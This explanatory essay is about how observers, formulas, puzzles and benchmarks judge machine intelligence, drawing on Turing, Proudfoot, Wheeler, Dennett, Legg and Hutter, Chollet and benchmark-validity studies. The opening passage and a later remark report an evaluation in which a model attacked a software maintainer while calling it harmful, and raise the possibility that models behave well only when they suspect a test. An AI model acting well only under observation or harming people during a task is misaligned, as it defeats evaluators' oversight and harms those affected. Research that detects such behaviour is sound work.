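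A model may also behave well only when it suspects a test. It would then get the same results as a well-behaved model in every test it recognises, just as the two ticket programs agree on every trip where the express pays more. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model reliably acts as intended. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less and considered this possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests.

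More tests of the same kind will not separate these explanations. Researchers need simulations that a model can't distinguish from real use, which gives the model the interrogator's role of trying to tell the two apart. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated.

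## How much of the verdict depends on the observer?

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better or had only become better at spotting tests. Two people could reasonably favour different explanations of the same results. Similarly, Turing thought that a judgement of intelligence depends about as much on the observer as on the thing observed.

### A chess game in 1948

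In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on its properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, or if we see little plan in it, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. One person may therefore think a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

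Turing suggested a small experiment on these lines. Computers were hard to come by in 1948, so he used a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper. Two rather poor chess players, A and C, sit in different rooms. C plays against either A or a paper machine that B operates, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had done a less tidy version of this himself, but gave no results. Elsewhere in the report he said that playing a paper machine gives a definite feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive". C may have that feeling while B, who sees the same moves, knows that he is only following rules.

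Turing returned to the subject in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing said that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard what it does as "a sort of unimaginative donkey work" and no longer as thinking. He added that one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. A thinking machine would then be one that does interesting things without our really understanding how.

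On that definition, neuroscientists would end human thought by explaining it, which few people will accept. On a more cautious reading, an explanation removes the temptation to say that something thinks but doesn't change whether it does. Scholars disagree about which reading is closer to what Turing meant by an "emotional concept".

### Intelligence as something like colour

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, argues that an emotional concept is what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one that applies to a thing partly because of how suitable observers react to it. Colour is the usual example. On a simple theory of this type, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Anyone who wants a similar theory of intelligence has to say who the normal observers are and what conditions they need.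 Proudfoot finds both in Turing's game, and her formula comes to this:

A computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

"Unrestricted" means that the interrogator can raise almost any subject, whereas in 1948 C could only play chess. An "average" interrogator is not an expert on machines. The words "in the actual world" exclude Block's lookup machine, which nobody could build. Proudfoot writes "if" rather than "if and only if" because an intelligent machine might lose. Her pass mark is the man's success at passing for a woman.

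Proudfoot's reading explains some odd features of the game. If Turing had cared only about the machine's behaviour, he could have given it a list of tasks, with no deception and no human rival. He built the game around the interrogator's mistakes, which makes sense if the interrogator's reaction is part of what he meant by intelligence. Proudfoot finds the same pattern in his remarks on free will. When critics said that a machine could only do what its programmers ordered, Turing asked whether a machine could surprise us. He was inclined to say that a machine that did something interesting and unexpected had originated it, as we would of a pupil.

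Other scholars read the 1948 passage differently. The philosopher Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning against prejudice. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot acknowledges that Turing called some objections to thinking machines "purely emotional", meaning irrational, but finds nothing in his section on the concept of intelligence to suggest that the concept is a source of error. Shlomo Danziger thinks Turing meant that a machine is intelligent once society sees it as intelligent. But Turing called it absurd to settle the question by Gallup poll, and he said in 1952 that when a machine does something clever, people look at how it works, find the method "really rather base", and decline to call it thinking.

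### Why this does not license any verdict

Even if a theory of colour refers to observers, grass doesn't become red because we decide it is. Grass looks green because of what it does to light, and someone who sees it as grey has unusual eyes or is looking at dusk. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, makes the same point about intelligence. Turing gave the object's properties as much weight as the observer's state of mind, and only certain observers in certain conditions count. She concludes that for Turing intelligence is real, even though the concept is emotional.

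She also answers the complaint that such judgements are merely subjective. Philosophers sometimes call a judgement objective when it is free of personal bias, and the game has features that remove bias. The interrogator can't see the machine, so can't mark it down for its looks. The interrogator also questions a person and a machine together, so a tendency to see minds everywhere should help both equally over enough games.

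Proudfoot's early essay *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* goes further and says that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a thing is intelligent. That would undercut a sceptic who says that a machine fooled everyone under fair conditions but still isn't really intelligent, because "really" would have nothing to refer to.

The comparison with colour is weakest here, because interrogators learn, while normal colour vision changes very little from one generation to the next.

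ELIZA might have fooled an average interrogator in 1966, but it fooled few of Jones and Bergen's. If "average" means average at the time, a program could be intelligent in one decade and not in the next without changing. Proudfoot could tie the formula to one particular group of interrogators, but she would need a reason for choosing that group.

A machine can also seem intelligent without seeming human. Jones and Bergen's interrogators took ignorance as a sign of a person, so a machine can lose by seeming too clever. This doesn't refute a formula that makes winning sufficient but not necessary for intelligence, because losing then proves nothing. But it makes a win harder to interpret, because the interrogator may have picked the witness who seemed less able.

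### Water and fool's gold

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent, but he distinguishes two versions of the idea. On the "transparency" model, being red is just looking red to the right people in the right conditions. The "reference-fixing" model suits water better. People first picked out water by its look, feel and lack of taste, and then discovered that it was H<sub>2</sub>O. What counts as water now depends on its chemistry, so a strange sample of H<sub>2</sub>O that didn't look or feel like water would still be water. Similarly, a mineral that looks like gold may be fool's gold.

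Wheeler thinks Turing's view of intelligence fits the second model. When an average interrogator takes a machine for a thinker, we provisionally count it as one because we presume that the right kind of computation produces its replies. If we look inside and find something else, we can change our minds. The computation could run on very different hardware, so this view doesn't rule out intelligent Martians.

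Wheeler has three arguments, and the most interesting is about experts. Turing did not want experts on machines to serve as interrogators because they are too ready to see what a machine does as donkey work, so he evidently thought such an expert could be wrong. On the transparency model, Wheeler says, the expert is wrong simply because she disagrees with a novice, which is a strange reason to count her as wrong. On the reference-fixing model, she is wrong about what kind of processing intelligence requires.

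He next argues that the transparency model risks being circular. It explains redness by sensations of red, which are not themselves red, but it explains intelligence by an interrogator's judgements, which themselves require intelligence. Finally, unlike the transparency model, the reference-fixing model can account for a machine that passes the test with the wrong internal workings.

Proudfoot wrote that it would be anachronistic to ask whether Turing's account concerned the concept of intelligence or the property, since his remarks suggest both. Wheeler replies that one concept cannot work in both ways, and that her claim that no inner process amounts to thinking commits her to transparency. In 2022 she said she would answer him in a separate paper, but her published work already contains part of a reply. In the 1952 broadcast Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody may "go behind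 the scenes and criticise the method". Proudfoot says Turing agreed, while Wheeler says only that Turing didn't object. Either way, Newman's remark is awkward for a reading on which looking behind the scenes settles the verdict.

Her side can answer the other points. Barring the expert may be like hiding the label from a wine taster, who is qualified but would judge better without seeing it. And because the formula covers only computers, her side can assume the interrogator is intelligent without circularity.

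As an account of how we use the word, though, Wheeler's version seems better. When Pfungst exposed Clever Hans, people concluded that the horse had never been able to add, not that he had been able to until that day. The trouble with Wheeler's version is that we know what water turned out to be but don't know the equivalent for intelligence. There may be more than one answer, just as jade turned out to be two different minerals. And since nearly all our agreed examples of thinkers are people, we might mistake some peculiarity of human brains for the essence of thought.

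### The intentional stance

Dennett's account also gives observers a role, but makes prediction the test. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, an engineer could trace its circuits (the physical stance), and a programmer could assume that the program works as designed (the design stance). An opponent will usually assume instead that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so expect it to make a good move (the intentional stance).

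According to Dennett, if treating a system as a believer reliably predicts its behaviour, that is "all there is to being a true believer". Wheeler points out that this makes belief look response-dependent, since whether a system counts as a believer depends on whether we can predict its behaviour that way.

The obvious objection is that this makes having a mind depend on whether observers find it useful to attribute one. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a human body could predict our behaviour without attributing beliefs and desires to us, but it would be absurd to conclude that we had none.

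Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose a Martian and a human overhear a woman on the telephone, and gather that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. The Martian gets the same answer from trillions of calculations, and can't see how the human managed it with so little information. The human has found a pattern in people's behaviour that exists whether or not anyone uses it.

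We also can't apply the strategy to whatever we like. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict already. Simple devices such as thermostats are harder to exclude, and Dennett accepts that there is no sharp line between them and us.

The stance can also mislead an observer who applies it to too little behaviour. Mythos 5 called the attack on a software maintainer harmful, and someone who took that as a guide to its aims would have expected it to stop, but it carried on. On Dennett's account, the observer should then look for beliefs and aims that predict both what the model said and what it did, and may find that no simple set does.

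### Seeing a mind too readily

People often see understanding in a computer's output when there is none, a habit known as the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to ELIZA in private even though she had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program. Weizenbaum later wrote that a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

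Judges also mistake people for machines. At the first Loebner contest in 1991, half the judges took a program that made whimsical remarks for a person, and some took Cynthia Clay, who was there to answer questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. One of them reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Hayes and Ford mention a woman in a Loebner contest whom a judge took for a machine because she wrote so well.

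Those judges treated good writing as a sign of a machine, but recent readers of poetry treated it as a sign of a human. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers who weren't told who had written ten poems judged the AI-written ones human 61% of the time and the human-written ones 55% of the time. They also rated the AI poems higher, at 5.30 out of seven against 4.18. With each extra point a reader gave a poem, they were about 11 percentage points more likely to call it human. This association misled them because AI had written most of the better-liked poems.

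An observer's verdict can depend on strictness as well as skill. Suppose an interrogator meets one witness at a time and can tell people from machines moderately well, with a d′ of 1. Her verdicts will depend on how much evidence she wants before she calls a witness human:

| How strict she is | People she calls human | Machines she calls human |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84% | 50% |
| Middling | 69% | 31% |
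| Strict | 50% | 16% |

The machines' success rate falls from 50% to 16% because the judge is stricter, although the machines and her ability to tell them from humans haven't changed. Researchers can separate strictness from skill here because they know which witnesses are machines. Nobody has a list of which machines are intelligent, so when two people disagree about that, we can't tell whether one is more perceptive or just stricter.

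### Rating an argument by its supposed author

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, examined whether people's opinions of AI affect how they judge its reasoning. They gave 129 students at a Chinese university two passages about why Chinese children lack critical thinking, one written by a chatbot from the technology company Baidu and the other by a student. The readers, who did not know which was which, rated the reasoning in each from 1 to 5, explained their ratings, gave their opinion of AI writing and guessed which passage the chatbot had written. About nine in ten guessed correctly.

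Seventy readers rated the student's passage higher, 33 preferred the AI's, and 26 rated them equally. The AI's passage was clearly organised but cited research that did not exist, and the readers who preferred it praised its evidence without noticing this. Those who preferred the student's passage, which was vivid but not very logical, tended to mistake its fluency for good reasoning.

In a follow-up, 233 students rated the same passages and answered 23 questions about AI writing. Cun and colleagues excluded those who rushed and those who guessed the author wrongly, which left 204. The student's passage averaged 3.60 and the AI's 3.36. The questions covered five groups of opinions, and readers' opinion of AI's logic was the one most strongly linked to which passage they preferred. Cun and colleagues conclude that preconceptions about AI influence how people judge its reasoning.

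The evidence for that is weak. The study did not vary what readers believed, so it shows a correlation at most. The questions about AI seem to have come after the passages, so readers who disliked the AI's passage may have thought less of AI as a result. The study also dropped readers who guessed wrongly, and they could have shown whether ratings follow the supposed author or the text. The printed averages point the wrong way, since the readers listed as preferring the AI's passage had a lower opinion of its logic (3.46 against 3.76 out of 6), though the column labels may be swapped. The ethics statement names two British universities with no evident connection to the study, which is another reason to doubt the details.

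Experiments that change the label but keep the text the same are more informative, and their results are mixed. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people read a very short story with a human byline, an AI byline or none. The byline made no reliable difference to how creative, original or enjoyable readers found the story, but they thought it had taken far longer to write when it had a human byline. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred AI-written relationship advice whichever label it carried. Almost a third of them failed a check on whether they remembered their instructions, so they may not have taken in the label.

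Readers can change their verdict on a text when they learn that an AI helped write it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader thought a text was well written, but after hearing that an AI had helped, felt that "it lacked a soul" and lowered the rating, although the text was unchanged.

### Refusing a mind out of pride

Turing expected resistance to the idea of thinking machines. In 1948 he listed reasons for it, including people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellect and the religious belief that building such machines was impious. He thought purely emotional objections "do not really need to be refuted". Proudfoot recounts that Turing suggested in 1950 that people who needed to believe in human superiority wanted consolation more than argument. Philosophers call this attitude human chauvinism. The charge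 is still made today. An essay from the Long Now Foundation argues that people who are not too committed to human exceptionalism can simply acknowledge that intelligent machines have arrived.

People stop using the word "thinking" for a task once a machine succeeds at it. In 1996, when the computer Deep Blue was playing Garry Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Language models have moved opinions both ways. *Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5* (2023) notes that far more people than in 1950 would now agree that computers can be intelligent, but that success can also make people less inclined to agree, as it did its writers.

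Changing one's mind like this is not always chauvinism. Deep Blue won by examining far more positions than any person could, and someone who learns this discovers that it is possible to play superb chess without doing what grandmasters do. It doesn't follow that grandmasters aren't thinking. Chauvinism is a more reasonable suspicion when people raise the standard without having learned anything new about how the machine works, or when they demand something of machines that many people couldn't do either. Saying in advance what would change your mind is a good protection against both mistakes.

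### A character on request

GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's test with the persona prompt and failed with the minimal one. Whether it "can" pass depends on what one is asking for:

| Criterion | Verdict on GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| People take it for the human when it has a character to play | Pass |
| People take it for the human when it knows only the rules | Fail |
| It works out for itself what would seem human | Fail, if Bergen is right |
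| Proudfoot's formula | Unknown |
| Wheeler's version | A provisional pass at best, until someone looks inside |

Proudfoot's formula yields no verdict because nobody ran the game between the man and the woman for comparison. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without its character, which would have been enough to pass if men had fooled the interrogators in 30% of games. It would have needed the character if men had fooled them in 40%.

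Jones and Bergen think the need for a prompt makes no real difference. Without instructions, a model would fail for trivial reasons, such as saying that it was an AI, and its makers could train it to behave by default as it now does when prompted. Bergen later told UC San Diego that models may be less able to work out what seems human, which suggests that the prompt matters more.

These views are compatible because they concern different abilities. The prompt described a character but contained none of the lines, so GPT-4.5 had to know how such a person would answer a stranger's questions about their day. ELIZA could have done nothing with the same prompt. The ability to play the character was therefore GPT-4.5's own. But Jones and Bergen decided that it should play this character, and their trials of other prompts had given them information about what works that GPT-4.5 never had.

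The missing ability matters a good deal to someone who thinks understanding other people is a large part of intelligence, but it is irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether strangers online could be bots, because whoever runs the bot can supply the brief.

Newer models may have less trouble with this. In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT 5.2 passed with a brief it had written itself, though one small experiment is modest evidence. Segersven and Henttonen still had to ask for the brief, and they added an instruction about the length of the answers. A strict observer could count either as help. But human witnesses also get instructions before they play, and nobody credits their ability to seem human to the experimenter.

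## Do other ways of measuring intelligence avoid these problems?

Whether GPT-4.5 passed depended partly on who was judging and what they counted as help. One remedy is to measure intelligence without an interrogator. Several proposals would do this, but in each, someone must decide what counts towards intelligence and how much.

### A score over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions and reduced them to one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula. An agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, takes actions, and an environment responds to each one with an observation and a reward. The agent's score is

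Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent and μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Σ (sigma) adds up the weighted rewards from every environment a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

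Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, but its fifth term is 58. An agent that always expected something like 58 would do badly in most simple environments.

The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does the chess computer Deep Blue, because it earns a high reward in only one rather complex environment. A program that just records which actions earned rewards and repeats them scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

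Legg and Hutter's formula needs no interrogator, and a machine gains nothing by pretending to be bad at arithmetic. But they admit they don't know how well a human would do, since much of the brain is specialised for handling what our senses supply, so nobody can check the formula against the one example of intelligence that everyone accepts. Nobody can calculate it exactly either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. A real test would need a substitute for K, the length of that description, and a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building such a test is not straightforward.

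### How a change of language reverses a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K does too. Suppose only two environments exist. One is chess, and the other, which resembles an example of Legg and Hutter's, rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last. A simple learner earns the full reward of 1 in the alternating game and nothing at chess, and a chess program does the reverse.

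| Language for measuring complexity | Alternating game | Chess | Simple learner scores | Chess program scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary one | 5 bits, weight 1/32 | 12 bits, weight 1/4,096 | 0.031 | 0.0002 |
| One with the rules of chess built in | 8 bits, weight 1/256 | 3 bits, weight 1/8 | 0.004 | 0.125 |

The chess program goes from far behind to far ahead, although neither agent has changed. Real descriptions would be much longer, but adding the same number of bits to all of them would not affect the ranking.

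Mathematicians can often ignore this dependence. A translator of fixed length lets one language run programs written in another, so changing languages alters any K by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but it matters a great deal when ranking agents, because 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

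Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the problem remains in the full formula, which has infinitely many environments. They use an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it receives the full reward for ever, or to "hell", where it receives none. One can choose a language that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent then scores above 0.999 if its first action leads to heaven and below 0.001 if it leads to hell.

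Hutter had earlier described AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No one could build it, but by Legg and Hutter's formula it is the most intelligent agent possible. Leike and Hutter show that a different language can give AIXI a score close to zero, and that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a language in which its score is almost the highest possible. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

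A defender can reply that nobody would choose such absurd languages. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter also regard the bad languages as unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a short translation into some standard language, but choosing the standard raises the same problem, as did Armstrong and Mindermann's "reasonable" languages. In practice we would probably recognise a sensible language partly because it ranked agents as we expected, so the scores would still depend on our own judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity altogether, though it supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments.

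The formula does not avoid Block's objection either. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can come as close as you like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for a long enough opening period and then repeating one action forever. Anyone who agrees with Block that a lookup table isn't intelligent will conclude that the formula measures something other than intelligence.

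The measure also assumes that the agent is trying to earn reward. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because avoiding reward takes as much skill as seeking it. An agent as able as AIXI but with the opposite aim would score lower than one that acts at random. Legg and Hutter mention a milder version of this problem in research on animals. When an animal fails to earn its food, it may be unable to solve the task or may not have worked out what the task is.

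### Learning a lot from a little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) thinks the Turing test is a "red herring" because it leaves the measuring to unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. He also rejects a universal scale, because human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, for example, but very bad at finding the longest one. He therefore thinks measuring intelligence requires a human frame of reference.

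Chollet's main argument is that skill is not intelligence. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so they must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a chess computer, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet uses this to explain why people stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. He thinks they are often right, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who made the program.

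Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new situations were from the old ones. By this definition, if two players with similar prior knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent.

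Chollet's definition deals with the lookup machine better than Legg and Hutter's formula does. The machine has every answer stored before the test begins, so it acquires no skill and scores zero for learning, however well it talks. But we can give it that score only if we know what it started with, which its answers do not show. Chollet has in effect conceded Block's point that it matters how a system came to behave well.

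*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. Chollet does not claim to have found the only correct definition.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to fit his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then gets a new grid and draws the result, choosing its size and the colour of every square. Chollet allowed three attempts and counted a puzzle as solved only if every square was right.

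The test can be fair only if everyone starts with similar knowledge. Chollet used a theory from developmental psychology about what people are born with, called Core Knowledge. His puzzles assume that the test-taker

- sees the world as made of objects that hold together and persist,
- expects some things to act towards goals,
- can count and compare small numbers, and
- understands basic geometry, such as symmetry and being inside something.

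The puzzles in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus do not require language or facts learned at school. He wrote that such a test should not be used to compare systems that have more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Language models have read an enormous amount of text before they attempt the puzzles, so by his standard a language model's high score is hard to interpret.

According to *PotARCin* (September 2026), the best models solve nearly all of the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The paper examines whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned the rule, in which case it should be able to apply that rule to closely related puzzles.

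The organisers have replaced the test twice. The first replacement, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same type. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on its private set. Competition entries are not the leading companies' strongest models, so that figure does not show how well the best AI could do, even in 2025.

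ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, uses games in place of puzzles. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and must discover both the rules and the aim by trying things. *Schema* (September 2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels, plus 110 games that the organisers keep back. The score for each level is the number of actions people needed the first time they played, divided by the number the player needs, then squared (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). An AI that takes 40 actions where people took 20 gets (20 ÷ 40)², or 25%. Chollet suggested something similar in 2019, writing that a better test would measure how much feedback a player needs before it gets a task right.

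Counting actions is closer to Chollet's definition than counting correct grids, though it still ignores what the player knew beforehand. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency, and treats this as support for his theory. But his definition concerns how much knowledge and experience a system needs, and he mentions computing costs only as a possible addition. Legg and Hutter would leave them out entirely. They point out that if a rat could solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

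*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the organisers design each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". That is a good way to find out what AI can't yet do, but it makes a low score poor evidence about intelligence in general. If someone chose tasks that were easy for AI and hard for people, people would seem unintelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related criticism that the test may measure a talent for one type of puzzle.

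In 2019 Chollet wrote that one weakness of ARC was that nobody had established whether success on it predicts success at anything else. He called his hopes for it "highly speculative" and compared them with Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would bring broad abilities. The models that now do well on ARC-AGI-1 can also do many useful things, but this does not settle the question, because they might have learned those things from their training data whether or not ARC measures intelligence.

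### An exam in ten parts

The third approach borrows tests that psychologists give to people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides that versatility and skill into ten abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points.

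| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These figures are over a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since then, but they still show how much the total depends on how the abilities are weighted. If only the first four abilities counted, GPT-5 would score 90% and GPT-4 45%. If only the three kinds of memory counted, they would score 27% and 20%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a form of "amnesia".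 They recommend reporting all ten scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that in people a severe weakness in one ability usually causes serious problems overall, so it compares different ways of combining the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores. Multiplying them instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero for storing memories. The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula depend on a choice of language, and the weights in the ten-part exam depend on a committee's sense of what matters. In both cases a different choice can change the result, though the exam makes the choice easy to see.

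It also compares machines with people in ways that may have little to do with intelligence. In one of the speed tests, the candidate has to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. French's islanders made the same kind of mistake with their seagull test for flight.

Legg and Hutter had already objected in 2007 to testing machines this way. Human intelligence tests are designed on the assumption that the person taking them is not a collection of separate tricks for answering test questions. That is true of people, but a programmer could give a machine one routine for number sequences and another for verbal analogies. The machine might get a respectable IQ and be almost useless at anything else. Language models are much less narrow than that, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many of the models' abilities improve together as more computing is used to train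 them. But they also describe models that use a strength to make up for a weakness. A model that cannot form lasting memories may keep a huge amount of text in its working memory instead, which can make it look more capable than it is.

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), most of the debate about AGI has ignored what psychologists know about testing human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, but the knowledge they use is about people, and it is an open question whether machine intelligence should be divided into the same ten abilities.

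### What a benchmark score is evidence of

Psychologists ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it is said to measure. They cannot observe intelligence or personality directly, so they look for several kinds of evidence. A good test should cover all the important parts of the quality, correlate with other tests of the same quality but not with tests of unrelated ones, and predict what people do outside the test. By this standard, the win rate in a Turing test is a poor measure of intelligence, since prompting a model to adopt a persona can double it.

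Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Keyword and AI screening narrowed down an initial 46,114 articles, and 29 experts read the rest.

| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
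| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used a statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were of things that experts define differently or have no clear definition for. The percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same article did not always agree. Their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The articles also date from 2024 or earlier.

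One of their examples shows how a benchmark can mislead even when nobody has cheated. The AIME is an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so the people who set it choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still make mistakes with larger numbers. The score accurately records how the model did on the AIME, but it is weaker evidence of general mathematical ability.

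### Explaining a concept and then misusing it

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will reveal it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of questions a "keystone" if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A keystone is also a good test for a machine if the machine can misunderstand the concept only in ways that a person might. If machines can go wrong in ways that people never do, they may answer every question in the keystone correctly and still not understand the concept.

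To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined.

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28%, where guessing gives 50% |
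| Write an example of it | 0.40 | 40% |
| Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the error rate for the task with two possible answers, so that 1 would mean guessing. The reported 0.55 therefore looks worse than the actual error rate of 0.275. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then wrote lines that did not rhyme and recognised that they did not.

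The study assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, which teachers may doubt. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which would be unnecessary if a correct definition were enough to show understanding. Some of the answers were also matters of opinion, such as whether posts on an internet forum showed particular psychological biases, and a model might reasonably disagree with the experts who judged them. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

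The logical point does not depend on the error rates, however. An exam score predicts how a model will do on more questions of the same sort. To conclude that the model understands, we also need a reason to think its mistakes would be like ours, and the score can't provide one.

### Results that anyone can check

Some achievements can be verified without relying on an impression or on an assumption about what a test measures. One example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing guess about when a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards. The counterexample was found with the AI model Fable and showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A sceptic can check the algebra without having any opinion about Fable. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely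 quick, and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

Exam results in mathematics have changed as quickly. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The technology news site QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models.

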